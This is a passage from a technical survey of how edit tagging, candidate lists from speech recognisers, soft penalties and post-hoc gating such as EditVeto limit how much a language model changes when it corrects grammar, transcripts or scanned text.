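| Free system by Grundkiewicz and colleagues | 100 million synthetic examples and 2 million Wikipedia edits | 70.2% | 48.0% | 64.2 |

For every 100 edits in the reference, the small free model made about 231, of which 14 matched. LaserTagger made about 54, of which 26 matched, even though its phrase list excluded 60% of the training sentences and left it about 1,600 to learn from.

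The difference comes mainly from copying. A model that rewrites freely has to learn from examples how to reproduce a word, and it can fail on words it has rarely seen. LaserTagger copies any word perfectly with its "keep" tag, so it only has to learn where to make changes.

The third row shows that a free model can learn to copy and correct well with enough data, in this case more than 20,000 times as many examples. LaserTagger was never trained on the same data, so the row doesn't show that free writing is better when data is plentiful, and a later tagger suggests that it isn't. In *GECToR*, Omelianchuk, Atrasevych and colleagues (2020) trained a tagger on nine million synthetic sentences and about a million real ones. It scored an F0.5 of 72.4 on the BEA-2019 test set, compared with 64.2 for the best single free model in their comparison.

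When the task was joining sentences, LaserTagger's advantage depended on the amount of training data. With 4,500 examples, LaserTagger matched 25.7% of the targets exactly and the free model based on BERT matched none. With 45,000, the free model was ahead, by 43.7% to 38.5%. With the full 4.5 million, both matched about 54%. These figures come from small models. A current large language model can copy a sentence without any extra training, so needing less training data is a smaller advantage today.

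### Longer lists, reordering and open vocabularies

Grammarly's GECToR has 5,000 tags in total, and ten times as many phrases or rules to choose from as LaserTagger. Most of the tags replace a word with a particular other word or add a particular word after it. Another 29 are general rules, such as making a noun plural, joining two words with a hyphen or changing the form of a verb. The verb rule uses a dictionary of conjugations, so the same tag turns "go" into "goes" and "write" into "writes".

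With 5,000 tags, the system could make at most 89.5% of the corrections in CoNLL-2014, another standard English test set, without these rules and 98.1% with them. These figures are not directly comparable with LaserTagger's 40% because they count single corrections, while LaserTagger's figure counts whole texts. If each correction independently has an 89.5% chance of being covered by the tags, the system could fully correct a sentence with four errors only 64% of the time.

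GECToR can give each word only one tag per pass, so it goes over the text repeatedly. For example, the first pass turns "A ten years old boy go school" into "A ten-years old boy goes school". The second produces "A ten-year-old boy goes to school", and the third adds the full stop. Repeated passes also widen the range of possible outputs, because each pass can add a word after one that an earlier pass inserted. With enough passes, GECToR could produce a long invented sentence from the words in its tag list. In practice, it made 934 of its 958 corrections on CoNLL-2014 in the first two passes.

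Tags also make it easy to control how much the model edits. Omelianchuk and colleagues added a fixed amount to the probability of "keep" and left a sentence unchanged unless the predicted probability that it contained an error was high enough. On CoNLL-2014, this raised precision from 66.7% to 77.5% and lowered recall from 49.9% to 40.2%. The user can adjust this trade-off by changing two numbers, while the training method of Staruch and colleagues offers a similar trade-off but requires retraining the model to adjust it.

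Spelling errors remain difficult. *An Extended Sequence Tagging Vocabulary for Grammatical Error Correction* (2023) notes that GECToR can correct a misspelling only if the right word is on its list, and that it must learn each misspelling separately. A list of a few thousand common words is unlikely to include oxiconazole or oxycontin. A tagger without those words could not have put the opioid into the medical dictation, but it also could not have restored the antifungal. The study adds a tag that sends the word to an ordinary spellchecker. The model then only flags the misspelling, and the spellchecker's dictionary determines which words can replace it.

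Other researchers removed the list. Felix tags words to keep or delete, marks places for new text and can reorder the kept words. A second model then fills the marked places with any tokens from its vocabulary. This raises coverage to 100%.

An open vocabulary did not always help. Mallinson and colleagues tested versions of Felix on machine translations from English into German. Their measure counts the insertions, deletions, replacements and moves needed to reach the reference, so lower is better:

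| System | Words it can insert | Can reorder words | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | – | 24.5% |
| LaserTagger | listed phrases | no | 24.3% |
| Felix with a phrase list | listed phrases | yes | 22.5% |
| Felix without reordering | any | no | 29.1% |
| Felix | any | yes | 21.9% |

The version that could insert any word but not reorder made the translations worse than leaving them alone. To move a word, it had to delete the word and write it again somewhere else. New text made up 42% of the output it had to produce, against 17% for the version that could reorder. Allowing a harmless edit such as reordering can therefore reduce how much text a model has to invent. When reordering was allowed, limiting insertions to a fixed list of words worked almost as well as allowing any word.

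*EdiT5* (Mallinson, Adamek and colleagues, 2022) built on T5, Google's free-writing model, and combined tags and reordering with a small decoder that writes the inserted text token by token. When trained on only 450 examples of joined sentences, EdiT5 matched 28.6% of the targets exactly, compared with 10.8% for T5. With 4.5 million examples, T5 was slightly ahead, at 65.5% to 65.0%. Without its extra training in repairing artificially damaged text, EdiT5's score with 450 examples fell to 1.9%, so the edit format alone was not enough to help with so little data.

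On grammar correction, EdiT5 scored an F0.5 of 71.6 against T5's 72.4 and was about 30 times as fast. The edit format accounts for only part of that speedup, since reducing T5's decoder from 12 layers to one made T5 8.5 times as fast and lowered its score by only 0.6 points. EdiT5 was about 3.5 times as fast as this smaller T5 because it wrote only the insertions. Corrected sentences in this data averaged 24.7 tokens, of which EdiT5 had to write 4.6. If the source and target share no words, EdiT5 has to write the whole target, as an ordinary free-rewriting model does.

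In *Levenshtein Transformer*, Gu, Wang and Zhao (2019) describe a model that deletes tokens, inserts blanks and fills the blanks from its full vocabulary, repeating the cycle until nothing changes or it reaches a limit. It can use these operations to revise a poor translation or to generate one from an empty text.

Speech researchers developed their own versions, partly because live transcription needs a fast corrector. According to *CTC-Seeded Token Edit Refinement for Non-Autoregressive Speech Recognition* (Huang and Wang, 2026), FastCorrect first predicts how many tokens should replace each source token. Zero deletes the token, and two or more lengthen the text. The model then writes all the output tokens at once. Predicting the lengths keeps the output aligned with the source, but the model can still change any word into another. *Mask the Correct Tokens* (2022) reports that FastCorrect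 lowered the error rate on AISHELL-1, a set of Mandarin recordings, from 4.83% to 4.16%. That is a larger relative improvement than Fang and colleagues got on AISHELL-1 with a general language model and several rounds of checking, although the recognisers differed and FastCorrect was trained for the task.

Yang, Li and Peng (2022), in *ASR Error Correction with Constrained Decoding on Operation Prediction*, limit more strictly where the model can change the text. Their model first marks each token to keep, delete or change, and the decoder writes only where the mark is "change". This made correction at least three times as fast as with an ordinary model that rewrites freely, without losing accuracy. Ziętkiewicz (2024), in *Tag and correct*, pairs a tagger with a separate module that applies its corrections. He argues that in a commercial product, avoiding new mistakes may matter more than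 the overall gain in accuracy.

### Edits written by a language model

The systems above need a specially built network. A general language model can instead write the edits as text, and a program can apply them to the original to produce the full correction. Kaneko and Okazaki (2023), in *Reducing Sequence Length by Predicting Edit Spans with Large Language Models*, trained models to give the position of each change and the new words. The output was as little as 21% of the length of a full rewrite, with comparable accuracy on four tasks.

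Giving positions as numbers requires the model to count words, which language models do unreliably. Zhang, Stahlberg and Kumar (2025), in *Predicting Compact Phrasal Rewrites with Large Language Models for ASR Post Editing*, replaced the numbers with quoted text. They illustrate the formats with a learner's sentence that begins "Since we do not to bring cash to pay" and ends "enormous time have been saved". It needs two edits, adding "need" and changing "have" to "has":

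| Format | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| Numbered positions | 4 4 need, 16 17 has |
| Old and new phrase | rewrite: not to, not need to, rewrite: time have been, time has been |
| New phrase only | rewrite: not need to, rewrite: time has been |

The format with the old and new phrases is ordinary search and replace. When given only the new phrase, the program uses the words at each end as anchors. For "time has been", it finds "time" and "been" in the source and replaces whatever is between them with "has".

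Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2, a Google language model, to correct transcripts of the LibriSpeech audiobook recordings, using each format in turn. They also trained it to rewrite the transcripts in full:

| Method | Error rate, easier half | Tokens written | Error rate, harder half | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 6.6% | – | 11.4% | – |
| Full rewrite | 2.7% | 20 | 6.2% | 18 |
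| Numbered positions | 3.4% | 4 | 7.5% | 5 |
| Old and new phrase | 3.0% | 7 | 7.1% | 10 |
| New phrase only | 3.0% | 6 | 6.8% | 8 |

Full rewriting was the most accurate. The model had trained on transcripts from the same recogniser and the same kind of recording, so it had learned both what to fix and what to leave alone. The format with only the new phrase was nearly as accurate and used 56–70% fewer output tokens. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure running time, but it depends heavily on how many tokens a language model writes. They also didn't count corrected errors separately from newly introduced ones, so the results don't show whether the edit formats left more of the correct words unchanged.

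The format with numbered positions did worst even though it can express every correction exactly. If the model writes a number that is off by one, the program replaces the wrong word. *Causal Edit Serialization* (2026) instead uses a component that points directly to a place in the source, so the model doesn't have to write the position as a number.

Quoted text can match more than one place, as it did in the *Copy-as-Decode* test. In the learner's sentence, the anchors "not" and "to" match both "not to" and the longer stretch "not to bring cash to". The program picks the leftmost and closest pair, which is correct here, but this rule can put a correct edit in the wrong place. Suppose a transcript reads "take one tablet at breakfast and one tablet at dinner", and the doctor said "capsule" the second time. If the model writes "rewrite: one capsule at", the program changes the breakfast dose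 instead.

More context makes this less likely. With three words on each side, the edit becomes "breakfast and one capsule at dinner", which fits only one place. Zhang and colleagues measured how often perfectly chosen edits rebuilt the correct transcript. When the edits left out the old phrase, the share rose from 96.8% with one word of context on each side to 99.8% with three. When they included the old phrase, one word was enough for 99.98%. The formats therefore lose almost no accuracy when the edits are perfect, so most of their extra errors must come from which edits the model chose or how it wrote them.

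If the quoted words do not occur in the source, the program discards the edit. This loses a correct repair when the model misquotes the context. It also blocks some bad edits, but only by accident, because the program checks the quotation and not the new words. For example, the edit "rewrite: denies chest pane, denies chest pain but reports shortness of breath" quotes the dictated note correctly, so the program would apply it and add the invented symptom.

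### Limits on where the text changes and on what goes in

An edit format with an open vocabulary limits where the text changes but not which words the model can insert. If the model lists many edits, even the limit on location protects little of the text.

Diffusion language models start with a block of blanks and fill in many at once over several rounds, instead of writing from left to right. Some can also replace a token they filled in earlier. But if a word is missing near the start of a block, all the later words are one place off, and the model may have to replace every one of them.

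Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Replacement*, taught such a model to insert and delete. They created its training edits by finding the longest common subsequence of the draft and the target, the same comparison that LaserTagger uses to build its phrase list. The insertion operation only opens a blank in front of an existing token, and the model fills the blank from its whole vocabulary in a later round.

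The new operations raised the model's average score on 12 tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills from 54.9 to 57.1, although five of the 12 scores fell. When the model had to fill every blank in a block at once and then repair the result, the gain was much larger, from 27.5 to 47.2. Inserting and deleting helped the model fix its own drafts, but it had no outside text to preserve. In the standard setup, the decoder accepted every change that the model proposed to an existing token, however unsure the model was.

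A system can keep an open vocabulary and still restrict where the model makes changes. Huang and Wang's editor corrects a speech recogniser's transcript with access to the recording. It can insert, delete or replace any token, but the program accepts a change only where the recogniser's confidence is below 0.7. The full system lowered the word error rate from 3.5% to 2.6% on the easier half of LibriSpeech and from 7.9% to 5.8% on the harder half. Part of that gain came from other changes, including extra training for the editor and a method that makes it rely more on the audio. The restriction prevents the editor from damaging correct words that were recognised with high confidence, but it also leaves high-confidence mistakes uncorrected.

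## Limiting the output to a recogniser's candidates

When the text is a speech transcript, a program can also restrict which words the corrector uses. A recogniser scores many possible transcripts of a recording before it outputs one, and the runners-up usually sound similar to what the speaker said. A corrector that can only choose among these candidates can invent little. For the dictated note, the recogniser's list might well contain "patient denies chest pain", but probably not the invented shortness of breath.

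In *ASR Error Correction using Large Language Models*, Ma, Qian and colleagues (2024) compared this limit with free generation on a small corrector they had trained and on two versions of ChatGPT.

### N-best lists and lattices

Many recognisers build a transcript piece by piece with beam search. At each step, the program extends every partial transcript it holds and keeps only the few with the highest scores. The transcripts that remain at the end of the recording form the N-best list. They often differ in only a word or two.

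A lattice is a graph that stores many more transcripts compactly. Each path from start to finish is one transcript, and paths share the stretches where their transcripts match. In *N-best T5*, Ma, Gales and colleagues (2023) build a lattice by merging two partial transcripts when their last few tokens are the same. Suppose a recogniser is considering "he grasped the little passing" and "he clasped the little parcel". The two paths can meet at "the little" and then separate, so the lattice also contains "he grasped the little parcel", which was not one of the original two. A lattice with ten such two-way choices would have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths.

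In the *N-best T5* study, the recogniser had a word error rate of 7.06% on the harder half of LibriSpeech. A perfect chooser would have lowered this to 4.66% by picking from the five best transcripts, 4.34% from the ten best and 3.00% from the lattice.

### Four ways to decode

Let x be the recording, Z the N-best list and G the set of paths in the lattice. The recogniser gives a transcript y the probability P_R(y | x). The corrector reads the whole list and gives y the probability P_C(y | Z). Ma and colleagues define four ways to pick the output ŷ:

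Free: ŷ = argmax over all y of log P_C(y | Z)

N-best: ŷ = argmax over y in Z of [(1 − λ) log P_R(y | x) + λ log P_C(y | Z)]

Closest: ŷ = the candidate in Z with the smallest Levenshtein distance to the free output

Lattice: ŷ = argmax over y in G of [(1 − λ) log P_R(y | x) + λ log P_C(y | Z)]

"Argmax" means the y that gives the highest value. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the corrector's score counts relative to the recogniser's.

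In the study's example, the recogniser's three best transcripts are, in order, "he grasped the little passing", "he grasped the little parcel" and "he grasped the little puzzle". ChatGPT, correcting freely, wrote "he grasped the little parcel". This matches the second candidate exactly and differs from each of the others by one word, so the closest method picks the second.

That method matters when the free output is not on the list. If ChatGPT had written "he grasped the small parcel", the distances would be 2, 1 and 2, and the program would restore "little". If the speaker had said "pistol" and ChatGPT had guessed that word, all three distances would be 1, and any candidate the program picked would be wrong.

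For the N-best method, suppose the recogniser gives the three candidates probabilities of 0.5 ("passing"), 0.3 ("parcel") and 0.2, and the corrector gives them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. With λ = 0, only the recogniser's probabilities count, so "passing" ranks first. "Parcel" ranks first once λ is above about 0.2. A lattice made from these three candidates would add no new candidates, because the three differ only in the last word.

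The closest method needs only the candidate list and the corrector's output, so it works with any chat model. The N-best formula needs the corrector's probability for each candidate, and the lattice method also needs access to the recogniser's internal steps.

### A small corrector on familiar and unfamiliar speech

Ma and colleagues trained T5, the Google model that EdiT5 built on, to correct two recognisers. One was a Transducer that had learned only from LibriSpeech's audiobooks. The other was a small English version of Whisper, OpenAI's recogniser, which had learned from a far wider range of recordings. Each recogniser got its own T5 corrector, which learned from that recogniser's transcripts of LibriSpeech. These are the word error rates on the harder half of the LibriSpeech test set:

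| Method | Transducer | Whisper |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 6.90% | 7.37% |
| Free | 6.37% | 6.39% |
| N-best, ten candidates | 6.15% | 6.69% |
| Closest of ten candidates | 6.24% | 6.52% |
| Lattice | 6.10% | – |
| Ceiling of ten candidates | 4.25% | 4.73% |

Every limit on the output helped the Transducer's corrector but hurt Whisper's. Ma and colleagues think Whisper's corrector had learned the recogniser's typical errors so well that the candidate list mostly hindered it.

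The *N-best T5* study offers a reason why limiting the output can help. Language models represent words with similar meanings in similar ways, so a free corrector sometimes writes a synonym that sounds nothing like the recording. The limit improved results even with λ at 1, where the recogniser's scores have no influence, so part of the benefit came from the limit itself. The best λ was around 0.75.

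In the same study, moving from ten candidates to the lattice reduced the lowest achievable error rate by 1.34 percentage points, but the corrector's actual error rate fell by only 0.04 points. The lattice contained better transcripts, but the corrector usually failed to pick them.

Novosad (2026), in *The Anatomy of the CTC Oracle Gap*, found a similar problem with longer lists. On a development set of audiobook recordings, the error rate from always choosing the best candidate fell from 4.44% with 16 candidates to 3.53% with 128. But the recogniser's scores became a poorer guide to which candidate was best, as the strength of their correlation with the actual error rate fell from 0.57 with four candidates to 0.27 with 128. Eleven ways of rescoring 16 candidates using the recogniser's own information brought no significant improvement.

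Novosad used RoBERTa, a language model, to estimate how plausible each candidate was as English, then used those estimates to pick the candidate with the fewest expected character errors. With 128 candidates, this lowered the word error rate on the test set from 5.96% to 5.42%. The 0.54-point gain is statistically significant but small compared with the 2.49-point gap between the recogniser and its ceiling on the development set.

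The limit mattered most when the T5 corrector met speech or a recogniser that it had not trained on. Artie, in the table below, is a set of short sentences read aloud:

| Transcripts | Corrector trained for | No correction | Free | N-best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, TED talks | Whisper | 3.89% | 4.56% | 3.64% |
| Whisper, Artie | Whisper | 9.03% | 9.16% | 8.14% |
| Transducer, audiobooks | Whisper | 6.90% | 7.72% | 6.65% |
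| Transducer, TED talks | Transducer | 13.53% | 12.00% | 12.12% |
| Transducer, Artie | Transducer | 23.67% | 21.24% | 21.36% |

In the first three rows, free correction made the transcripts worse, while correction limited to the recogniser's candidates made them slightly better. In the last two, the transcripts were so poor that free correction helped, as expected when there are more errors to repair and fewer correct words to damage, and the limit made almost no difference.

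### GPT-4 and the ceiling

Ma and colleagues gave the five best transcripts to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with no extra training. The versions date from June 2023 and January 2024, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. Because the researchers couldn't use the N-best formula with these models, they numbered the candidates and asked for the best one. The results for GPT-4 were:

| Transcripts | No correction | Free | Chosen by number | Closest | Ceiling of five |
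|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transducer, audiobooks | 6.90% | 5.79% | 6.55% | 5.98% | 4.59% |
| Transducer, TED talks | 13.53% | 9.09% | 11.91% | 11.67% | 10.71% |
| Transducer, Artie | 23.67% | 17.35% | 20.97% | 20.40% | 17.95% |
| Whisper, audiobooks | 7.37% | 6.67% | 7.17% | 6.76% | 5.24% |
| Whisper, TED talks | 3.89% | 4.60% | 4.58% | 4.25% | 2.59% |
| Whisper, Artie | 9.03% | 7.53% | 8.46% | 7.86% | 5.59% |

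Free generation did best in five of the six rows. On the Transducer's output for TED talks, it reached an error rate of 9.09%. A perfect choice from the recogniser's five candidates would have left 10.71%, and a perfect choice from ten would have left 10.21%. On Artie, GPT-4 also beat a perfect choice from five candidates, but a perfect choice from ten would have done better, at 16.69%.

To make fewer errors than the best candidate, a model has to write correct words that the candidate lacks. One sentence in the study describes removing a stomach "without spilling its contents". All five candidates had "spinning" in place of "spilling". GPT-4 corrected the word, while GPT-3.5 and T5 left the error in.

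Part of GPT-4's loss under the limit came from choosing poorly among the five candidates. The closest method, which picks the candidate nearest to GPT-4's free rewrite, beat asking GPT-4 for a candidate's number in every row, although both methods chose from the same five.

All three methods also made Whisper's transcripts of TED talks worse, including the two methods that could output only Whisper's own candidates. Once the researchers removed punctuation and capitals, Whisper's five candidates for a TED recording contained only 2.6 different transcripts on average, and these often differed by missing or extra words. ChatGPT tended to pick the more coherent version, which led to more deletions. Limiting the output to a list of candidates does not prevent omissions if some of them already have words missing.

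T5 had improved the same Whisper transcripts with the N-best formula, which includes the recogniser's scores. The chat models received the candidates in order but without scores, and shuffling that order made no significant difference to their results. So the contrast between T5 and GPT-4 reflects both the strength of the models and the different ways their output was limited.

For GPT-3.5, the closest method lowered the error rate on the Transducer's audiobook transcripts from 6.64% to 6.29%. The method also repairs truncated output by mapping a fragment to the nearest candidate, which restores a full sentence. In *Can Generative Large Language Models Perform ASR Error Correction?*, Ma, Qian and colleagues (2023) had found 14 sentences that GPT-3.5 cut off after a few words.

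Adding candidates from a second recogniser can lower the minimum error rate a corrector can reach by choosing among them, without giving it any more freedom. With two candidates from Whisper and three from the Transducer, that minimum fell to 3.35% on the audiobooks. GPT-4 reached 4.72% when rewriting freely and 5.00% with the closest method, so the limit raised the error rate by only 0.28 points. A simple word-by-word vote among the same candidates gave 5.95%.

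### Correction or memory

GPT-4 might have supplied missing words from memory, since the test sets are public and its training data may have included the exact sentences. Ma and colleagues tested for this with 100 sentences from each set. They had GPT-4 replace words in each sentence with synonyms, then asked the model under test which version came from the named test set, with "neither" as a third option. One pair was "surrounded by sounds of church bell in sunlight and birdsong" and "encircled by noises of chapel chime in sunshine and avian melodies". They asked each question twice, swapping the order of the two versions. A model that was not trained on the test set should almost never pick the original.

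| Test set | GPT-3.5 picked the original | GPT-4 picked the original |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech audiobooks | 7% | 33% |
| TED talks | 5% | 22% |
| Artie | 14% | 15% |
| Broadcast recordings, restricted access | 4% | 2% |
| English speaking tests, not public | 3% | 9% |

GPT-4 had probably seen some of the public text, but its quiz scores do not match the pattern of its results. It scored highest on the quiz for LibriSpeech, where its result stayed above the ceiling, and lower for the two sets where it went below. GPT-3.5 scored only 5% on the TED quiz, yet the 2023 study by Ma and colleagues found that it reached 10.13% on the Transducer's TED talks, also below the ceiling, when the prompt included one worked example.

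The quiz can underestimate or overestimate how much a model remembers. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?*, the West Frisian study, cites evidence that closed models have safeguards against repeating training text, which could hide what they remember. A model could also pick the original simply because "church bell" is a more natural phrase than "chapel chime", though the low scores on the last two sets suggest that GPT-4 did not do this often.

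A better test uses sentences that cannot have been in the model's training data. Researchers built one in West Frisian, which about 400,000 people in the north of the Netherlands speak. Four people read aloud 103 sentences from a storybook that the researchers could not find online in electronic form, and 100 new sentences written by a native speaker. This gave 811 recordings. The researchers also used the Frisian part of Common Voice, a public collection of sentences read aloud. A recogniser that they had trained on 5.5 hours of Frisian speech supplied five candidates for each recording.

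GPT-5.1 either picked one of the recogniser's candidates or wrote a new transcript. On the public recordings, picking lowered the error rate from 13.5% to 12.1%, the same as a simple language model built from three-word sequences. Writing freely, with three examples in the prompt, lowered it to 8.9%, while always picking the best candidate would have given 9.6%. On the non-public sentences, writing freely with ten examples lowered the error rate from 21.1% to 13.8%, while the best candidates would have given 18.0%. Since these sentences were not public, GPT-5.1 did not need to remember them to do better than the best candidates.

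A recogniser's candidates can all miss the same words. In one example, the speaker read "der wiene mar sa'n tweintich minsken op de ynformaasjejûn" ("there were only about twenty people at the information evening"). None of the five candidates included "der" or "mar", and all of them split the last word in two. The best candidate had four errors for this nine-word sentence. GPT-5.1 picked one with five errors when it had to choose from the list, but wrote the whole sentence correctly when it could write its own version.

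On the public recordings, free writing improved 35.1% of the sentences, compared with 13.6% for picking from the recogniser's candidates, but it also made a larger share worse. On the non-public set, free writing improved 54.9% of the sentences and worsened 7.5%, correcting 1,129 errors and introducing 222, of which 89 were extra words.

These recordings suit a free corrector because the speakers read prepared sentences and the prompt told the model to fix grammatical errors. In spontaneous speech, the same instruction would also remove the speaker's own mistakes. The model's knowledge of Frisian mattered too. Qwen3-8B made the public transcripts worse in both modes, and after fine-tuning it left almost every sentence unchanged.

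### Newer results in Cantonese and English

A Cantonese system appears to support the opposite conclusion. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CantoASR*, fine-tuned Qwen2-Audio, a model that takes both audio and text, to correct transcripts from Whisper. They report these average character error rates over three sets of recordings:

| Decoding | One candidate | Five candidates | Ten candidates |
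|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 14.52% | 11.52% | 9.52% |
| "N-best" | 13.52% | 10.52% | 8.53% |
| Lattice | 13.02% | 10.03% | 8.04% |

In the "N-best" method here, the model corrects each candidate freely, and the program then picks among the corrected versions using both models' scores. This differs from the method that Ma and colleagues defined, and the output can contain words that were in none of the recogniser's candidates. With one candidate, there is only one corrected version to pick, so it is unclear where the one-point gain comes from. The gaps between the methods are also almost exactly 1.0 and 1.5 points whatever the number of candidates, and they barely vary between the three sets of recordings. Chen and colleagues don't explain this regularity, so the table is weak evidence that limiting the output helps a modern corrector.

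Stronger evidence for restraint comes from Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Voice Memory for Agentic Speech Recognition*. They express a correction as the share of the gap between the recogniser and its ceiling that it closes:

ρ = (error rate before − error rate after) / (error rate before − ceiling)

A perfect choice from the list gives ρ = 1. A value above 1 requires words from outside the list, and a negative value means that correction did harm. The formula puts results from different recordings on one scale:

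| Corrector and transcripts | Before | Ceiling | After | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 picking, TED talks through the Transducer | 13.53% | 10.71% | 11.91% | 0.57 |
| GPT-4 free, TED talks through the Transducer | 13.53% | 10.71% | 9.09% | 1.57 |
| GPT-4 free, TED talks through Whisper | 3.89% | 2.59% | 4.60% | −0.55 |
| GPT-5.1 picking, public Frisian | 13.5% | 9.6% | 12.1% | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.1 free, public Frisian | 13.5% | 9.6% | 8.9% | 1.18 |
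| GPT-5.1 free, non-public Frisian | 21.1% | 18.0% | 13.8% | 2.35 |
| MiniMax-M3 free, TED talks through Whisper | 4.1% | 2.9% | 4.4% | −0.25 |

The last row is from Yang and colleagues, who used MiniMax-M3, an open model with about 428 billion parameters. The model did the same kind of harm to clean TED transcripts as GPT-4 had done more than two years earlier. On financial news, 64% of its edits broke a correct token. Some of these edits only changed the format, such as writing "$" where the reference has "dollars", so the figure overstates the damage to meaning.

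One remedy is a short text file of rules for each type of recording. The model reads the file before every correction but can still write anything. A program proposes rules from past mistakes and keeps only those that improve the score on separate examples. Most of the accepted rules are instructions to leave text unchanged, such as "keep the verbatim ASR token; do not normalize". The share of harmful edits on financial news fell from 64% to 35%, and the error rate on TED talks fell to 4.2%, which is still slightly higher than with no correction.

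Yang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.90 between ρ and the initial error rate across nine sets of recordings, but the values they list give a correlation of only about 0.2. The set with the highest error rate, 25.6%, had a ρ of just 0.15. A high error rate doesn't guarantee that the candidates contain enough clues to correct the errors.

Another way to widen a narrow list of candidates is to add words that sound alike. *Graph-Based Phonetic Error Correction of Noisy ASR* (2026) describes a system that builds its candidates from a graph of similar sounds and then uses a language model only to rank them. Such a graph could supply "pain" as an alternative to "pane" even if the recogniser's own list did not include it. The study reports improvements over free correction with language models in English, Telugu, Spanish and Hindi.

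### Soft limits

A hard limit excludes some outputs, while a soft limit allows all outputs but scores them lower the more they differ from the source.

Sastre, Etcheverry and colleagues (2025), in *Post-OCR Correction Using Large Language Models with Constrained Decoding*, used one on typewritten documents from an archive on Uruguay's dictatorship. As Fonseca Cacho describes the method, the program mixes the model's next-token probabilities with a second set of probabilities based on how closely each token's characters match the scanned text. In its simplest form, such a mixture for a token t is

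P(t) = (1 − α) × P_model(t) + α × P_similar(t)

where α sets the strength of the limit. Suppose the OCR software read "militar" as "rnilitar". From the context alone, the model might give "policial" a probability of 0.5 and "militar" 0.3. If the similarity probabilities are 0.05 and 0.9, then with α = 0.5 "policial" scores 0.275 and "militar" scores 0.6. The scan decides between two words that both fit the sentence.

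Sastre and colleagues tested the method on more than 2,000 lines with hand-checked transcriptions. It gave lower character and word error rates than prompting or ordinary fine-tuning, and Fonseca Cacho notes that it also made fewer lines worse. But the method has to change the model's probabilities at every step of generation, so it cannot work with a model that a company offers only as a service that takes in and returns text.

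*A Training-free LLM-based Approach to General Chinese Character Error Correction* (2025) subtracts a penalty instead. For a source x and a complete output y, its score amounts to

score(y) = log P(y | prompt containing x) + log P(y) − distance(x, y)

The first term measures how well y works as a correction of x, the second measures how natural y is as text, and the third is the Levenshtein distance in characters. The program keeps the eight best partial outputs at each step.

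With natural logarithms and a penalty of 1 per character edit, changing "pane" to "pain" lowers the score by 2 points. The new version is therefore chosen only if the product of the two probabilities is at least e² ≈ 7 times as high for it as for the original. Adding " but reports shortness of breath" lowers the score by another 32 points, a factor of about 80 trillion. Long inventions are therefore very unlikely, but they remain possible.

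Short edits still incur only a small penalty. Changing "hypertension" to "hypotension" reverses the diagnosis but carries the same 2-point penalty as correcting "pane" to "pain". The misspelled drug name "oxyconosol" is four edits away from both oxiconazole and oxycontin. A penalty based on spelling could not separate them, but one based on sound would favour oxiconazole, the drug the doctor dictated.

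## Rewriting freely, then accepting or rejecting each change

A program can also wait until the model has finished its rewrite and then choose which changes to keep. Unlike a soft limit, this method needs only the source and the finished rewrite.

### How EditVeto works

Fonseca Cacho published EditVeto, a system of this kind for scanned historical documents, in November 2026. It works in five steps:

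1. A language model reads a whole passage, such as a paragraph or a page, and writes a corrected version. The prompt tells it to keep the old spelling, wording and punctuation.
2. A program aligns the rewrite with the scanned text character by character, with as few changes as possible.
3. The program groups neighbouring changes into blocks. Two changes share a block if no unchanged character separates them.
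4. A small language model, the gate, estimates the probability that each block brings the text closer to the correct version.
5. The program keeps the blocks that score above a threshold of about 0.5 and restores the scanned text everywhere else.

Suppose the scanned text reads "The musick at tbe Theatre" and the model writes "The music at the theatre". The two versions differ in three blocks. Changing "b" to "h" repairs a scanning error, but deleting the "k" modernises the spelling, and changing "T" to "t" removes the printer's capital. A perfect gate would accept only the "h", which gives "The musick at the Theatre".

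The gate has 0.6 billion parameters, far fewer than the models that do the rewriting. It reads the proposed change with 60 characters of scanned text on either side, along with figures such as the length of the block. To train it, Fonseca Cacho had two larger models rewrite 2,402 passages whose correct text was known, then applied each block separately to the scanned text. A block counted as helpful if the error rate fell and harmful if it rose, which gave about 160,000 examples. The scorer ignores capitals and punctuation, so blocks like the small "t" got no label and were left out of the gate's training.

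Blocks do not always separate good changes from bad ones. Suppose a rewrite of the dictated note "patient denies chest pane" corrects "pane" to "pain" but also adds that the patient reports shortness of breath. The shortest edit from the note to the rewrite only inserts characters, and it matches the "e" in "pane" with a later "e", such as the one in "reports". Every possible output therefore contains all the letters of "pane" in order, so the gate cannot produce "patient denies chest pain", which would keep the correction and drop the invented symptom.

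### A bound on the damage

Let x be the scanned text, z the rewrite and ŷ the output. E counts a text's character errors, and d is the Levenshtein distance between two texts. Fonseca Cacho proves that

E(ŷ) ≤ min { E(x) + d(x, ŷ), E(z) + d(z, ŷ) }

The number of errors in the output is at most the number in the scanned text plus the number of character changes the gate accepted. It is also at most the number in the rewrite plus the number of changes the gate rejected. If the gate rejects every change, the output is identical to the scanned text. The scorer removes capitalization and punctuation before counting errors, which can shift the numbers slightly.

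Even within the bound, the output can have more errors than either the original or the rewrite. Suppose a page has 20 wrong characters and the rewrite changes 26 characters, making 17 repairs and 9 new errors. The rewrite then has 12 errors. If the gate accepts 16 changes and rejects 10, the bound is the smaller of 20 + 16 and 12 + 10, which is 22. The output has 22 errors if the gate rejects ten repairs and accepts all nine new errors. It has four if the gate rejects all nine new errors and only one repair. The bound is the same in both cases, so the result depends on which changes the gate accepts.

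The inequality holds for any output, however a system produced it, because one character edit can add at most one error. The gate keeps the output close to the scanned text wherever it rejects a change. Like the error rate, the bound counts characters and doesn't measure changes in meaning.

### Telling a model where the errors are

Fonseca Cacho built and tested EditVeto on material from HIPE-OCRepair-2026, a competition in correcting text from scanned newspapers and books in English, French and German. *ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents* (Ehrmann, Boros and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules and results. Systems received the text without the page images. The main score is a variant of character error rate that cannot exceed 100%, because it divides the number of errors by the number of errors plus correct characters.

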